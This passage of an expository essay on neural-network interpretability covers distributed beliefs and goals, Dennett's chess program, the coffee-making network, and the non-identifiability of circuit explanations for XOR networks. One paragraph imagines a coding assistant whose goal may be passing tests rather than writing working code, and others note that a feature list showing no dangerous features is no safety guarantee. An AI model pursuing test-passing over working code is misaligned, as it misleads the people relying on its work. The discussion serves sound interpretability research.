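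They find the same mistake on both sides of the older debate. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks at best implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already study, so psychologists can learn nothing about cognition from them. Bechtel and Mundale argued that because psychologists have learned a great deal from neuroscience, multiple realization must be rarer than philosophers think. Both arguments assume that if a function has many realizers, studying one of them doesn't help us understand the function. Without that assumption, a psychologist can learn from a network even if it only implements something familiar, because descriptions of mental functions are usually vague enough that studying an implementation can help correct them.

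McGrath and Russin use chess as an example. People can play it on a board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, so a pawn is not identical to any particular kind of object. Someone who wants to improve their pawn play can ignore what the pawns are made of because they already know the rules. But the pieces' physical features can help an observer who has never seen chess and is trying to work out the rules from a game. On an ordinary board, the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they all move in the same way. If the players used coconuts of assorted sizes, the observer would lose that clue and have to rely more on watching the moves.

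## A chess program, a memory network and a coffee-making network: goals and beliefs with no separate location

In a 1977 review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, Dennett described a chess program's designer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many other things, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". Dennett took the tendency to be a by-product of the computations the program performed.

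Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a program could come to bring its queen out early. One program might check its pieces in order, from least to most valuable, and move on to the next piece only if it has found no good move so far. Its scoring might also favour aggressive moves, because the programmer was thinking of the middle of the game. Few moves are aggressive early on, so the program keeps reaching the queen. A different program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights, so if anyone has the goal of drawing out the queen, it is the opponent. Cummins also mentions a less interesting possibility, in which a general rule makes the program deploy whichever piece currently has the highest rating. This program does construct the goal of deploying the queen, but only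 during play, so a search of the code would miss it.

These programs all tend to bring the queen out, but through different mechanisms. They would behave differently in unusual games, because weak opponents would never draw out the queen of the tactically poor program. It's less clear that the programs share a goal. If a pawn blocked the queen, a program that had constructed the goal of deploying the queen could plan to move the pawn, provided it could plan at all. The others would move the pawn only by accident, so they don't have the goal of bringing the queen out.

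Dennett meant the story as an objection to Fodor, who held that to believe or want something is to stand in the right relation to an inner representation with that meaning, and that thinking is a causal sequence of such representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes Fodor's 1987 reply. He restricted the theory to core cases, in which a belief or desire plays a causal part in an episode of thinking. This excludes most people's belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter, which few of them represent until someone asks. Fodor also distinguished the representations a system handles from the rules it follows in handling them. The chess program represents the position of the pieces because it consults that information when choosing a move. It never consults a rule about the queen, so Fodor's theory doesn't require it to represent one.

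According to Cummins, even a line of code instructing the program to bring the queen out early wouldn't change this. The program would execute that line without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. By contrast, the program can use its record of the position as a premise and correct it when the opponent moves. Fodor's reply is a convincing defence of his theory, but it concedes that a tendency built into the way a system operates might have no representation. Researchers can hope to find a goal that a system consults, but they might find no representation of a built-in tendency, even though the system's behaviour in ordinary games could look the same.

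Rules and data are harder to separate in a neural network. The weights determine each step of the calculation, as a program's instructions do, but they also store what the network has learned.

### Two memories in four weights

A very small network can show how several memories share the same weights. It has two input units, two output units and four weights. The input pattern (1, 1) stands for "dog" and (1, −1) for "fish", while the output pattern (4, 2) stands for "fur" and (2, −4) for "scales". The network should output "fur" for "dog" and "scales" for "fish". The two input patterns are orthogonal, which means that the products of their matching entries add up to zero (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0).

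To store a pair, multiply every output number by every input number and write the products in a grid, which is called an outer product. Then divide by 2, the squared length of each input pattern, so that the answers come out at the right size. The two pairs give

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}2\\-4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

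and the network's weights are simply their sum:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row holds the weights of one output unit. For "dog" the outputs are (3 + 1, −1 + 3) = (4, 2), which is "fur". For "fish" they are (3 − 1, −1 − 3) = (2, −4), which is "scales". Both memories are intact, and they share every weight. The 3 in the top left corner is the sum of 2 from the dog memory and 1 from the fish memory. Changing it to zero damages both memories, because "dog" then produces (1, 2) and "fish" produces (−1, −4).

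One memory can still be deleted without affecting the other. Subtracting the grid for "fish" changes all four weights and leaves only the grid for "dog", so the network still outputs (4, 2) for "dog" but now outputs (0, 0) for "fish". The memory of fish was therefore separable even though it had no separate location.

The deletion depends on knowing how the network got its weights. Storing two other pairs, (1, 0) with (3, −1) and (0, 1) with (1, 3), would produce the same matrix. Someone who had only the four numbers could work out the network's output for any input, but couldn't tell which two pairs its builder had meant to store.

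With two input units, there's no room for a third pattern orthogonal to the other two, so a third memory would usually interfere with them. Networks can tolerate some interference. Superposition is the representation of more features than a network has dimensions, meaning, roughly, more features than it has units in the layer concerned. Take a layer of two units and three features, and give the features directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

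$$(1,\,0),\qquad (-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

We read a feature by multiplying its direction by the activations entry by entry and adding the results. If only the feature along (1, 0) is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a unit that sets negative numbers to zero recovers 1, 0 and 0. If two features are present at full strength, the same unit gives 0.5 for each of them and zero for the absent one. If all three are present at full strength, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as if none were present, so the scheme works only when few features are present at once. The hypothesis that real networks use this scheme comes from Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition*. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, considers the hypothesis relatively uncomplicated.

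In this example, every unit helps represent more than one feature, but a probe could still find a direction for each feature. A network can therefore have readable parts even when its features are distributed across its units.

### The case against beliefs in a distributed network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory stores information in this distributed way, then people have no beliefs or desires, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They left open whether human memory does work this way. They wrote mainly about beliefs but held that the argument extends to desires.

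According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense takes beliefs and desires to have three properties:

- They are separable. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else.
- They are meaningful. What a belief leads to depends on what it is about, and people who share a belief are alike in a way that supports predictions about them.
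- They are causally active, one by one. Alice wants to send some e-mails and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and either desire could take her to the office. Common sense allows that today only the wish to talk did so, although the other would have been enough if she hadn't had it.

Alice's case matters most for the study of goals. Her behaviour is the same whichever desire produced it, but common sense assumes there is a fact about which one did.

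To show a system without these properties, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, called Network A, to classify 16 sentences as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". Each sentence was encoded as 16 ones and zeros, one for each input unit. The network also had four hidden units and one output unit, giving it 73 weights and biases. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified some new sentences correctly, including "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

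They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were spread over the weights, and no identifiable part of B stored the extra fact. A conventional database would have stored it as a separate entry.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reconstructed the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no separate, identifiable part that represents any one proposition.
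2. So the representation of a particular proposition can't plausibly play a causal role in what the network computes.
3. Common sense requires particular beliefs to play causal roles in particular episodes of thought.
4. So if the best models of human thinking are networks of this kind, common-sense psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues added a point about multiple realization that Fodor had suggested to them. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would any number of others trained on slightly different lists. Ramsey and colleagues found no common feature of these networks, described in terms of units and weights, that could support a scientific generalization. They called the collection a "chaotically disjunctive set". Fodor had earlier raised the same objection to lists of brain states, and here it applies to the weights of networks with the same design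 and nearly the same training.

The comparison of A with B is weaker evidence than it looks. Two networks trained on the same 16 sentences would also have different weights if they started from different random numbers, so the differences don't show what learning about fish eggs changed. A better test would continue training A on the extra sentence and record which weights changed. Many probably would, but the four-weight example shows that a memory can still be separable when that happens.

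### Patterns, clusters and dispositions

Critics proposed that the network's beliefs are separate states that Ramsey and colleagues had overlooked. One candidate is the pattern of activation in the hidden units. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other sentences produce different patterns. Ramsey and colleagues answered that someone can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. The network also cannot have many of these patterns at once, although a person has many beliefs at once.

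Their answer is a weaker objection to identifying goals with patterns of activation. A goal that is guiding someone's behaviour only has to last until the task is done, and a pattern of activation could last that long in a network that carries activations forward from one step to the next. Their answer still counts against identifying a standing desire with such a pattern.

Clusters of activations are another candidate for beliefs, but they are coarser than beliefs and last only as long as the brief states they group. If sentences about fur produced similar activations, and sentences about scales produced different ones, the clusters would be meaningful. Networks with different weights might also share them, which would answer the complaint that such networks have nothing in common. But each cluster would correspond to a topic such as fur, not to the specific belief that dogs have fur.

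Network A has a lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern when it receives "Dogs have fur", just as a sugar cube has a disposition to dissolve even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions endure but denied that they can be separately active, as beliefs can be. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and he may have inferred that the butler is lying from either fact or from both. In Network A, they argued, the same weights underlie every disposition, so it makes no sense to say that one was active while another was not.

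The network with four weights shows that this last step doesn't hold for every distributed network. When the input is "dog", the fish memory contributes nothing to the output, even though every weight is in use, because the two input patterns are orthogonal. For the mixed input (1, 0), both memories are active, with the dog memory contributing (2, 1) and the fish memory (1, −2). But this result depends on dividing the matrix into those two memories. If we divide it into the other two pairs that give the same matrix, the input "dog" activates both. Network A is a further difficulty because its units put their sums through a curved function, so the contributions no longer simply add up.

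Egan objected to the move from step 1 to step 2. A state can be spread over many weights and still be a cause, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument that it can't. She also denied that anything separable at one level of description must be separable at a lower one. She cited a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which a single distributed representation can be added or deleted. Henry's case is also not quite an example of losing a single belief, since a man who forgets that the keys are in the refrigerator also forgets that something of his is in there.

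Ramsey and colleagues had anticipated part of this. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, but someone who knows the system well enough can still erase that sentence alone. They conceded that a network might have a similar hidden code, which would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that this was likely. In 1990 few tools existed for finding such a code. Their argument shows that a belief, and presumably a goal, needn't have a weight or unit of its own, but whether it can be separated in some other way depends on the network.

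### Making coffee without a goal unit

The psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out in 1951 that the same action can be followed by different actions in different contexts, so a person has to keep track of more than the last thing they did. Badre and Desrochers (2019), in *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, describe a common explanation of how people do this, in which someone making coffee keeps that overall goal in mind while setting subgoals, such as grinding the beans. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice had built a computer model of this idea in 2000, with units for simple actions, units above them for larger parts of the task, and "goal nodes" that controlled the flow of activation between levels.

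Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, built a network with none of these higher units. Its inputs were the features of the object in view and the object in hand. Each of its 19 outputs stood for an action, such as pouring or looking at the spoon. The 50 hidden units between the inputs and outputs also received their own activations from the previous step, and this loop was the network's only internal record of what it had already done.

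The coffee-making network was trained on four versions of a coffee routine, one of them 37 steps long, and two versions of a tea routine. At each step it had to produce the next action. In some runs, an input for "make coffee" or "make tea" was on only for the first step, so the network had to keep track of the task after that. It made no errors in 300 test runs. In the 100 runs without any instruction, it started from random activations and completed one of the trained sequences every time, making coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

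The coffee and tea routines could both include adding sugar from a packet, with the same actions and the same objects in view. Botvinick and Plaut plotted the network's hidden activations during these steps and found that the paths for the two tasks had similar shapes but lay slightly apart. The same activations carried both the current step and the larger task, so the network could go on to add cream when making coffee and to drink when making tea.

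Another version of the network simulated a waiter making drinks for three regular customers, who took no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. In a model with one unit per routine, a single unit for adding sugar would not represent the difference between the customers, but using several units would lose what their orders have in common. The network made all three drinks correctly and used very similar activations for the steps that the orders shared.

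Botvinick and Plaut also added random noise to the loop to imitate distraction and brain damage. A little noise produced mistakes mostly at the boundaries between subtasks, and more noise broke up the subtasks themselves. They compared these errors with the slips of healthy people and the more severe disorganization of some patients with brain damage. We might expect this gradual worsening if the same units carry all levels of the task. In Cooper and Shallice's model, gradually weakening the influence of higher units produced abrupt changes instead.

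No unit in the network stands for making coffee, and the same weights produce both drinks. But the network's activations differ between the two tasks, so a probe could probably identify which drink it was making. Patching could then test whether this difference controls behaviour. If adding the difference during tea making led the network to reach for the cream, the task would have a direction in activation space that can be read and that affects behaviour, though still no unit of its own.

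Botvinick and Plaut thought the network could behave as if it had goals. It kept sipping until the cup was empty, and it treated the sugar packet and the sugar bowl as interchangeable. They doubted that some routines, such as going for a walk, have a definite goal. But they accepted that people sometimes represent goals explicitly, and suggested that units for desired states could be added to the network.

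Cooper and Shallice (2006) replied with arguments and further simulations in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*. They concluded that explicit goals with causal effects are needed to explain how flexibly people act. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action*, a conference paper, also objected that the network couldn't account for goal-directed behaviour, and called its training implausible. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) answered in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken several superficial implementation details for fundamental problems with the theory.

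Some of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence of a goal. Someone who wants sweet coffee and finds the sugar bowl empty will look for a packet. Botvinick and Plaut's network had learned to use either, but its training routines never included an empty bowl. Even the sipping is a weak test, because the cup is always empty after two sips in the routines they printed. Their results show that a network can carry out a long, structured routine without goal units. The results give much less reason to think the network would correct its behaviour to get the coffee made, so it isn't a clear case of a goal without a location.

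Cooper later worked on a model that combined the two approaches. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal (2013) argued in *The Goal Circuit Model* that routine action depends on both intentional control and triggers in the environment, and that learning appears to reduce the need for intentional control. If so, one person could make the same coffee by different mechanisms at different stages of practice. An explicit goal might guide the first attempts, and something closer to Botvinick and Plaut's network might take over once the routine became a habit.

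### Reading attitudes from modern networks

In 2025 Chalmers proposed propositional interpretability, an attempt to find in AI systems what Ramsey and colleagues said distributed networks lack. Researchers would explain a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as what it believes, what it wants and how probable it thinks something is. A central challenge he proposes is thought logging, in which a second system would record all the relevant attitudes as they change.

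The experiments he discusses give mixed results on the three properties from 1990. The state that represented a square in the Othello network was separable enough for Li and colleagues to edit, had a clear meaning and affected the network's moves. But it was a passing state of the activations, which Ramsey and colleagues had said a belief can't be. Meng and colleagues edited standing information in the weights about the location of the Eiffel Tower, but the edit didn't carry over to prompts that began with Rome. Henry, by contrast, could normally answer a question about what is in the refrigerator after being told that his keys are there.

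Propositions also have structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a network needs more than the right concepts active together, since "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same ones. The same applies to goals, because a system that aims to protect the guard from the prisoner will act differently from one that aims to protect the prisoner from the guard. The Othello result concerns the network's representation of the state of the board. Researchers had trained the network to predict legal moves, so we can't tell from that representation whether it had a goal such as winning.

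Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that a complete list of a network's features would explain everything it does. His essay distinguishes two versions of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak version is that they represent some or many features this way, and he thinks there is now considerable evidence for it. The strong version is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. If the strong version were true and each direction had one meaning that people could understand, a long enough list of directions would describe the whole computation.

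Smith gives several reasons to doubt this. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with a long enough list might instead give each of the nine coloured shapes its own direction, which would hide how the model combines colour and shape. Some directions, such as one that counts how often an internal step has been repeated, might also have no meaning outside the computation.

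His main argument uses Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player may picture the board, but choosing a move on the pictured board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. At some point, something must produce the move without consulting another representation. Knowledge of how a knight moves could therefore lie in circuits that jointly produce legal knight moves, with no direction representing the rule. The chess system AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because of a search 200 moves deep, the reason for the choice may not be represented in any part smaller than the whole system.

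Smith extends this to goals. Many animals act as though they were trying to spread their genes, but they do so through many separate behaviours, and nothing inside them has to represent that aim. He suggests that an AI system could likewise pursue a goal effectively without representing it.

The examples show that a network can have goals and beliefs with no separate location, but not how common this is. AlphaZero's reason for a particular move may be tacit, but its search scores finished games as won, drawn or lost, so its goal of winning is fairly explicit. By contrast, spreading genes is a doubtful goal for a moth, which hardly adjusts its behaviour to achieve it. A moth that circles a lamp all night keeps steering in its usual way even when this no longer helps it reproduce. An observer could discover this by changing the moth's circumstances, without finding any feature inside it.

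According to Smith, how much this matters depends on what researchers want from a list of features. He uses sparse autoencoders himself and thinks they can help find examples of worrying behaviour, because networks do represent many things explicitly. But he objects to treating a list without dangerous features as a guarantee of safety. A full list of what Dennett's chess program represented would have included the pieces and their positions, but nothing about bringing the queen out early.

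## A network that computes XOR: many explanations of one mechanism

A search inside a network can also find too many explanations, all of which pass the same tests. The clearest example is XOR ("exclusive or"), an operation on two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. XOR is a function rather than a goal, but a network can compute it with so few units that researchers can list candidate explanations and check each one.

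Several formulas build XOR out of simpler operations. One is a "not-both" formula, (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). Another is an "only-one" formula, (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). Both output 0 for the input (1, 1), but their intermediate values differ. A OR B and A AND B are both 1 in the not-both formula, while both intermediate values are 0 in the only-one formula.

| Input (A, B) | A OR B | A AND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | XOR |
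|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An intervention can therefore distinguish the formulas. It starts from the input (1, 1) and replaces one intermediate value with the value it has on another input. In the not-both formula, taking A AND B from either (0, 1) or (1, 0) changes the output to 1, but taking A OR B from either input doesn't. In the only-one formula, taking A AND NOT B from (1, 0) changes the output, but taking it from (0, 1) doesn't. If researchers knew which units of a network held the two intermediate values, patching those units would show which formula the network used.

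### A network that fits both formulas

Usually they don't know which units to patch, and one network may fit both formulas in different places. Here is a small one, where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$d_1=[A-B]_+,\qquad d_2=[B-A]_+,\qquad e=[A+B-1]_+$$
$$u=[d_1+d_2+e]_+,\qquad v=[e]_+,\qquad \text{output}=u-v$$

An output above one half counts as 1. For (1, 1), the first layer gives (0, 0, 1), the second gives (1, 1), and the output is 0. The network also computes the correct output for the other three inputs.

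In the first layer, $d_1$ holds A AND NOT B and $d_2$ holds B AND NOT A. Because $u-v = d_1+d_2$, patching either unit always has the effect that the only-one formula predicts. In the second layer, $u$ holds A OR B and $v$ holds A AND B, and patching them always has the effect that the not-both formula predicts. Two researchers who each looked at only one of the layers would therefore report different algorithms, each with perfect evidence.

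Deleting parts doesn't settle the matter either. Without $v$, the network wrongly outputs 1 for (1, 1), so $v$ seems necessary. But if we delete $e$ as well, the network computes XOR again.

### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics. A model's parameters are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely. Two numbers are not identifiable, for example, if all we know is that they add up to 10. Explanations of a network are likewise non-identifiable if several incompatible ones pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues took an explanation to consist of an algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out, and they counted two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they differed in either.

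They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output to compute XOR perfectly. Then they searched it using two strategies common in interpretability research.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in the network and ran each one without the other units and connections. A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. For each circuit with zero error, they searched layer by layer for logic gates (operations such as AND and OR) that matched the units' activations. They found 85 zero-error circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

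A circuit can have so many readings because an activation can take many values, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as 1. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained, one unit was most active for (0, 0) and least active for (1, 1). With a cut-off of 0.321, the unit is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 0. With a cut-off of −0.003, it is a NAND gate, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1.

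The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that could carry its intermediate values. The test is interchange accuracy, which turns the swap described above into a score. While the network runs on a "base" input $b$, researchers patch the units that supposedly hold a certain value, using their activations from a "source" input $s$. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and repeat this for every pair of inputs:

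$$\text{interchange accuracy}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{algorithm's output}=\text{network's output}\big]$$

$N$ is the number of possible inputs, and the bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with a perfect score. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network implements or where.

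Interchange accuracy comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use to say when a system implements an algorithm. Roughly, the algorithm has to respond to interventions as the system does:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i))=\text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, $H$ is the algorithm, $\tau$ translates activations into the algorithm's values, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Whether $H$ counts as an explanation of the network depends on which translations researchers allow.

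The totals for the XOR network count explanations that differ only slightly as well as ones that differ a lot. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in their other network. The first two assign the same gates to all four hidden units and differ only in the gate at the output. But one unit is a NAND gate in half of the readings and a NOR gate in the other half, which is a real difference in what the unit is taken to compute. The search also left out gates spread over several units, so it missed some explanations.

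### Larger networks and several tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks trained to compute various logic gates, with hidden layers of two to five units. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Less than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out a substantial part of the network.

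Training a network of fixed size to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each task. The number kept falling up to four tasks, and changes beyond that were not statistically significant. Large language models perform many tasks, so there is some reason to hope that explanations of them are less ambiguous, though increasing a network's size has the opposite effect.

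In a larger test, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell images of handwritten 0s from 1s. The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units, and a narrow end with three units per layer. They could search only the narrow end, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the wide part contains even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Realistic data therefore don't remove the ambiguity, but the researchers had built the searchable part to be about as small as the XOR network.

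*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the question to trained language models from three families, testing every subset of the neurons that an analysis would normally report. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits change with choices of analysis that a careful researcher could defend, and that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so a researcher can't assume that one circuit that passes the tests will do as well as another.

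### One ambiguous mechanism or several mechanisms

Non-identifiability is easy to confuse with multiple realization. It means that several explanations fit one network, and the tests haven't determined which one correctly describes its mechanism. In multiple realization, different mechanisms perform the same function. Lever and rack-and-pinion corkscrews, for example, both remove corks, but their mechanisms differ even if engineers understand each of them completely.

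Suppose one team studies the first layer of the small network above and another team studies the second layer of an exact copy. They report different formulas because each has described a different part of the same mechanism, but a reader might wrongly conclude that XOR has two realizers. Different reports about two networks are therefore weak evidence of multiple realization unless each team has checked that the other's explanation fails on its own network.

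One network can still contain several mechanisms for the same function. If two separate circuits each compute XOR, and either takes over when the other breaks, the function is redundant and has two realizers. The 85 perfect circuits don't establish such redundancy. Each computes XOR when run alone, but that doesn't show what it contributes to the intact network, and many of the circuits may overlap or differ only by an idle connection.

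The two problems have different consequences for someone trying to read a goal. Suppose an engineer thinks a coding assistant's goal is to write code that works, but its activations also fit the goal of passing the tests, because the two coincided in every case examined. The engineer has not yet identified the goal, but more evidence from the same network might help, such as a case in which the tests contain a mistake. More cases can't help with XOR, because it has only four inputs and both formulas give the correct output for all of them.

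Multiple realization is still a problem after the engineer has correctly identified this assistant's goal, because studying this assistant further won't show which mechanism implements the same goal in another assistant.

### Putnam's rock and its counterpart in networks

At the extreme, every explanation would fit every system. Putnam argued for something close to this in 1988, when he held that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine defined by a table of states like the foraging animal's. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for a rock and an automaton that alternates between states A and B:

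1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences keep changing it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals, and call the rock's states in them $s_1$ to $s_7$.
3. Let $a$ be the state of being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and let $b$ be the state of being in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$.
4. The rock then goes through $a, b, a, b, a, b, a$, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

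Other groupings would match other automata. Putnam granted that a system must behave correctly to implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, but he argued that any system that does so implements every automaton with the same behaviour. If so, a network that computes XOR would implement every formula for XOR, and looking inside it for the right one would be pointless.

Chalmers replied that an implementation needs more than a matching sequence. The system must go on to $b$ whenever it is in $a$, however it got there, and a rock in slightly different weather might not. The system must also have counterparts for the automaton's other transitions, including those that never occur during the seven minutes. Bishop (2002) responded in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by defending the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program.

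Chalmers found that these requirements were still too easy to meet. A system with a record of all its inputs and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it satisfies them for every automaton with the right behaviour. He therefore proposed describing minds by automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate physical region, and the regions must affect one another as the components do. Very few systems meet this condition for a complex automaton.

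This rules out the rock but not every ambiguity. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes an electrical gate that outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 1 means more than 5 volts, and OR if 1 means more than 2.5. Shagrir argues that both readings satisfy Chalmers's conditions. They differ only in the cut-off between 0 and 1, as do the NAND and NOR readings of a network's unit.

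*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a counterpart to Putnam's claim for neural networks. If researchers may use any translation between activations and an algorithm's values, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, that the possible inputs are countable, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps. Because no two inputs share the same activations, a complicated enough translation can sort the activations into whatever groups the algorithm needs, much as Putnam sorted the states of the rock.

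Sutter and colleagues then tried this on language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one intermediate value, the order of the names. The researchers trained a flexible, non-linear translation to match this algorithm to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Interchange accuracy still reached 100%. The translation must have done computation that the models could not, so the perfect score was no evidence that the models used the algorithm.

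A linear translation, which can rotate and recombine activations but can't sort them arbitrarily, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Allowing only linear translations therefore avoids the triviality, and they are often sufficient. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. No set of its units corresponded to the intermediate judgements about each pair, but rotating the activations revealed them.

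The dilemma is that the restriction would hide any information a network holds non-linearly. The grid agent described earlier may hold its map this way, since a non-linear probe read the map far better than a linear probe did.

### Choosing which explanations to accept

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. They suggest instead that an explanation should account for all of the network's states, and that researchers should give causal grounds for leaving any part out. In the small network above, this requirement would mean describing both layers, which would remove the apparent conflict between the formulas but would not determine which of two cut-offs to use for the same unit.

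Another response is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network well enough for our purpose. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but give the same predictions. On this view, an engineer who can reliably stop a harmful behaviour needn't worry that another circuit would have worked as well.

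Predicting new cases is a demanding standard for an explanation. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may implement an algorithm under a contrived translation, but they deny that this is a good explanation. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging sameness, the same account should predict how the child handles arrows. The translation for random language models failed a test of this kind, because interchange accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. Predicting new cases is also the more useful standard for goals, since a goal has to hold across a range of circumstances.

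In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an explanation without first working out what it is. For each model, they make variants by changing parts that don't matter to the behaviour, so any correct explanation of the original should also fit the variants. They then check whether the model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. The score is near 1 if the two outcomes are about equally common, as they should be when the models work in the same way, and 0 if a model is always closer to its own variant.

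Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sorted the list and two that used counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how coarsely someone describes an algorithm.

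They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that works in the same way.

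The method only partly avoids non-identifiability. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva needed to know which parts didn't matter, and they relied on circuits that other researchers had found. If several circuits fit a model equally well, the choice among them determines which parts can be changed and could affect the score.

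## Networks that add on a clock face: two algorithms or one

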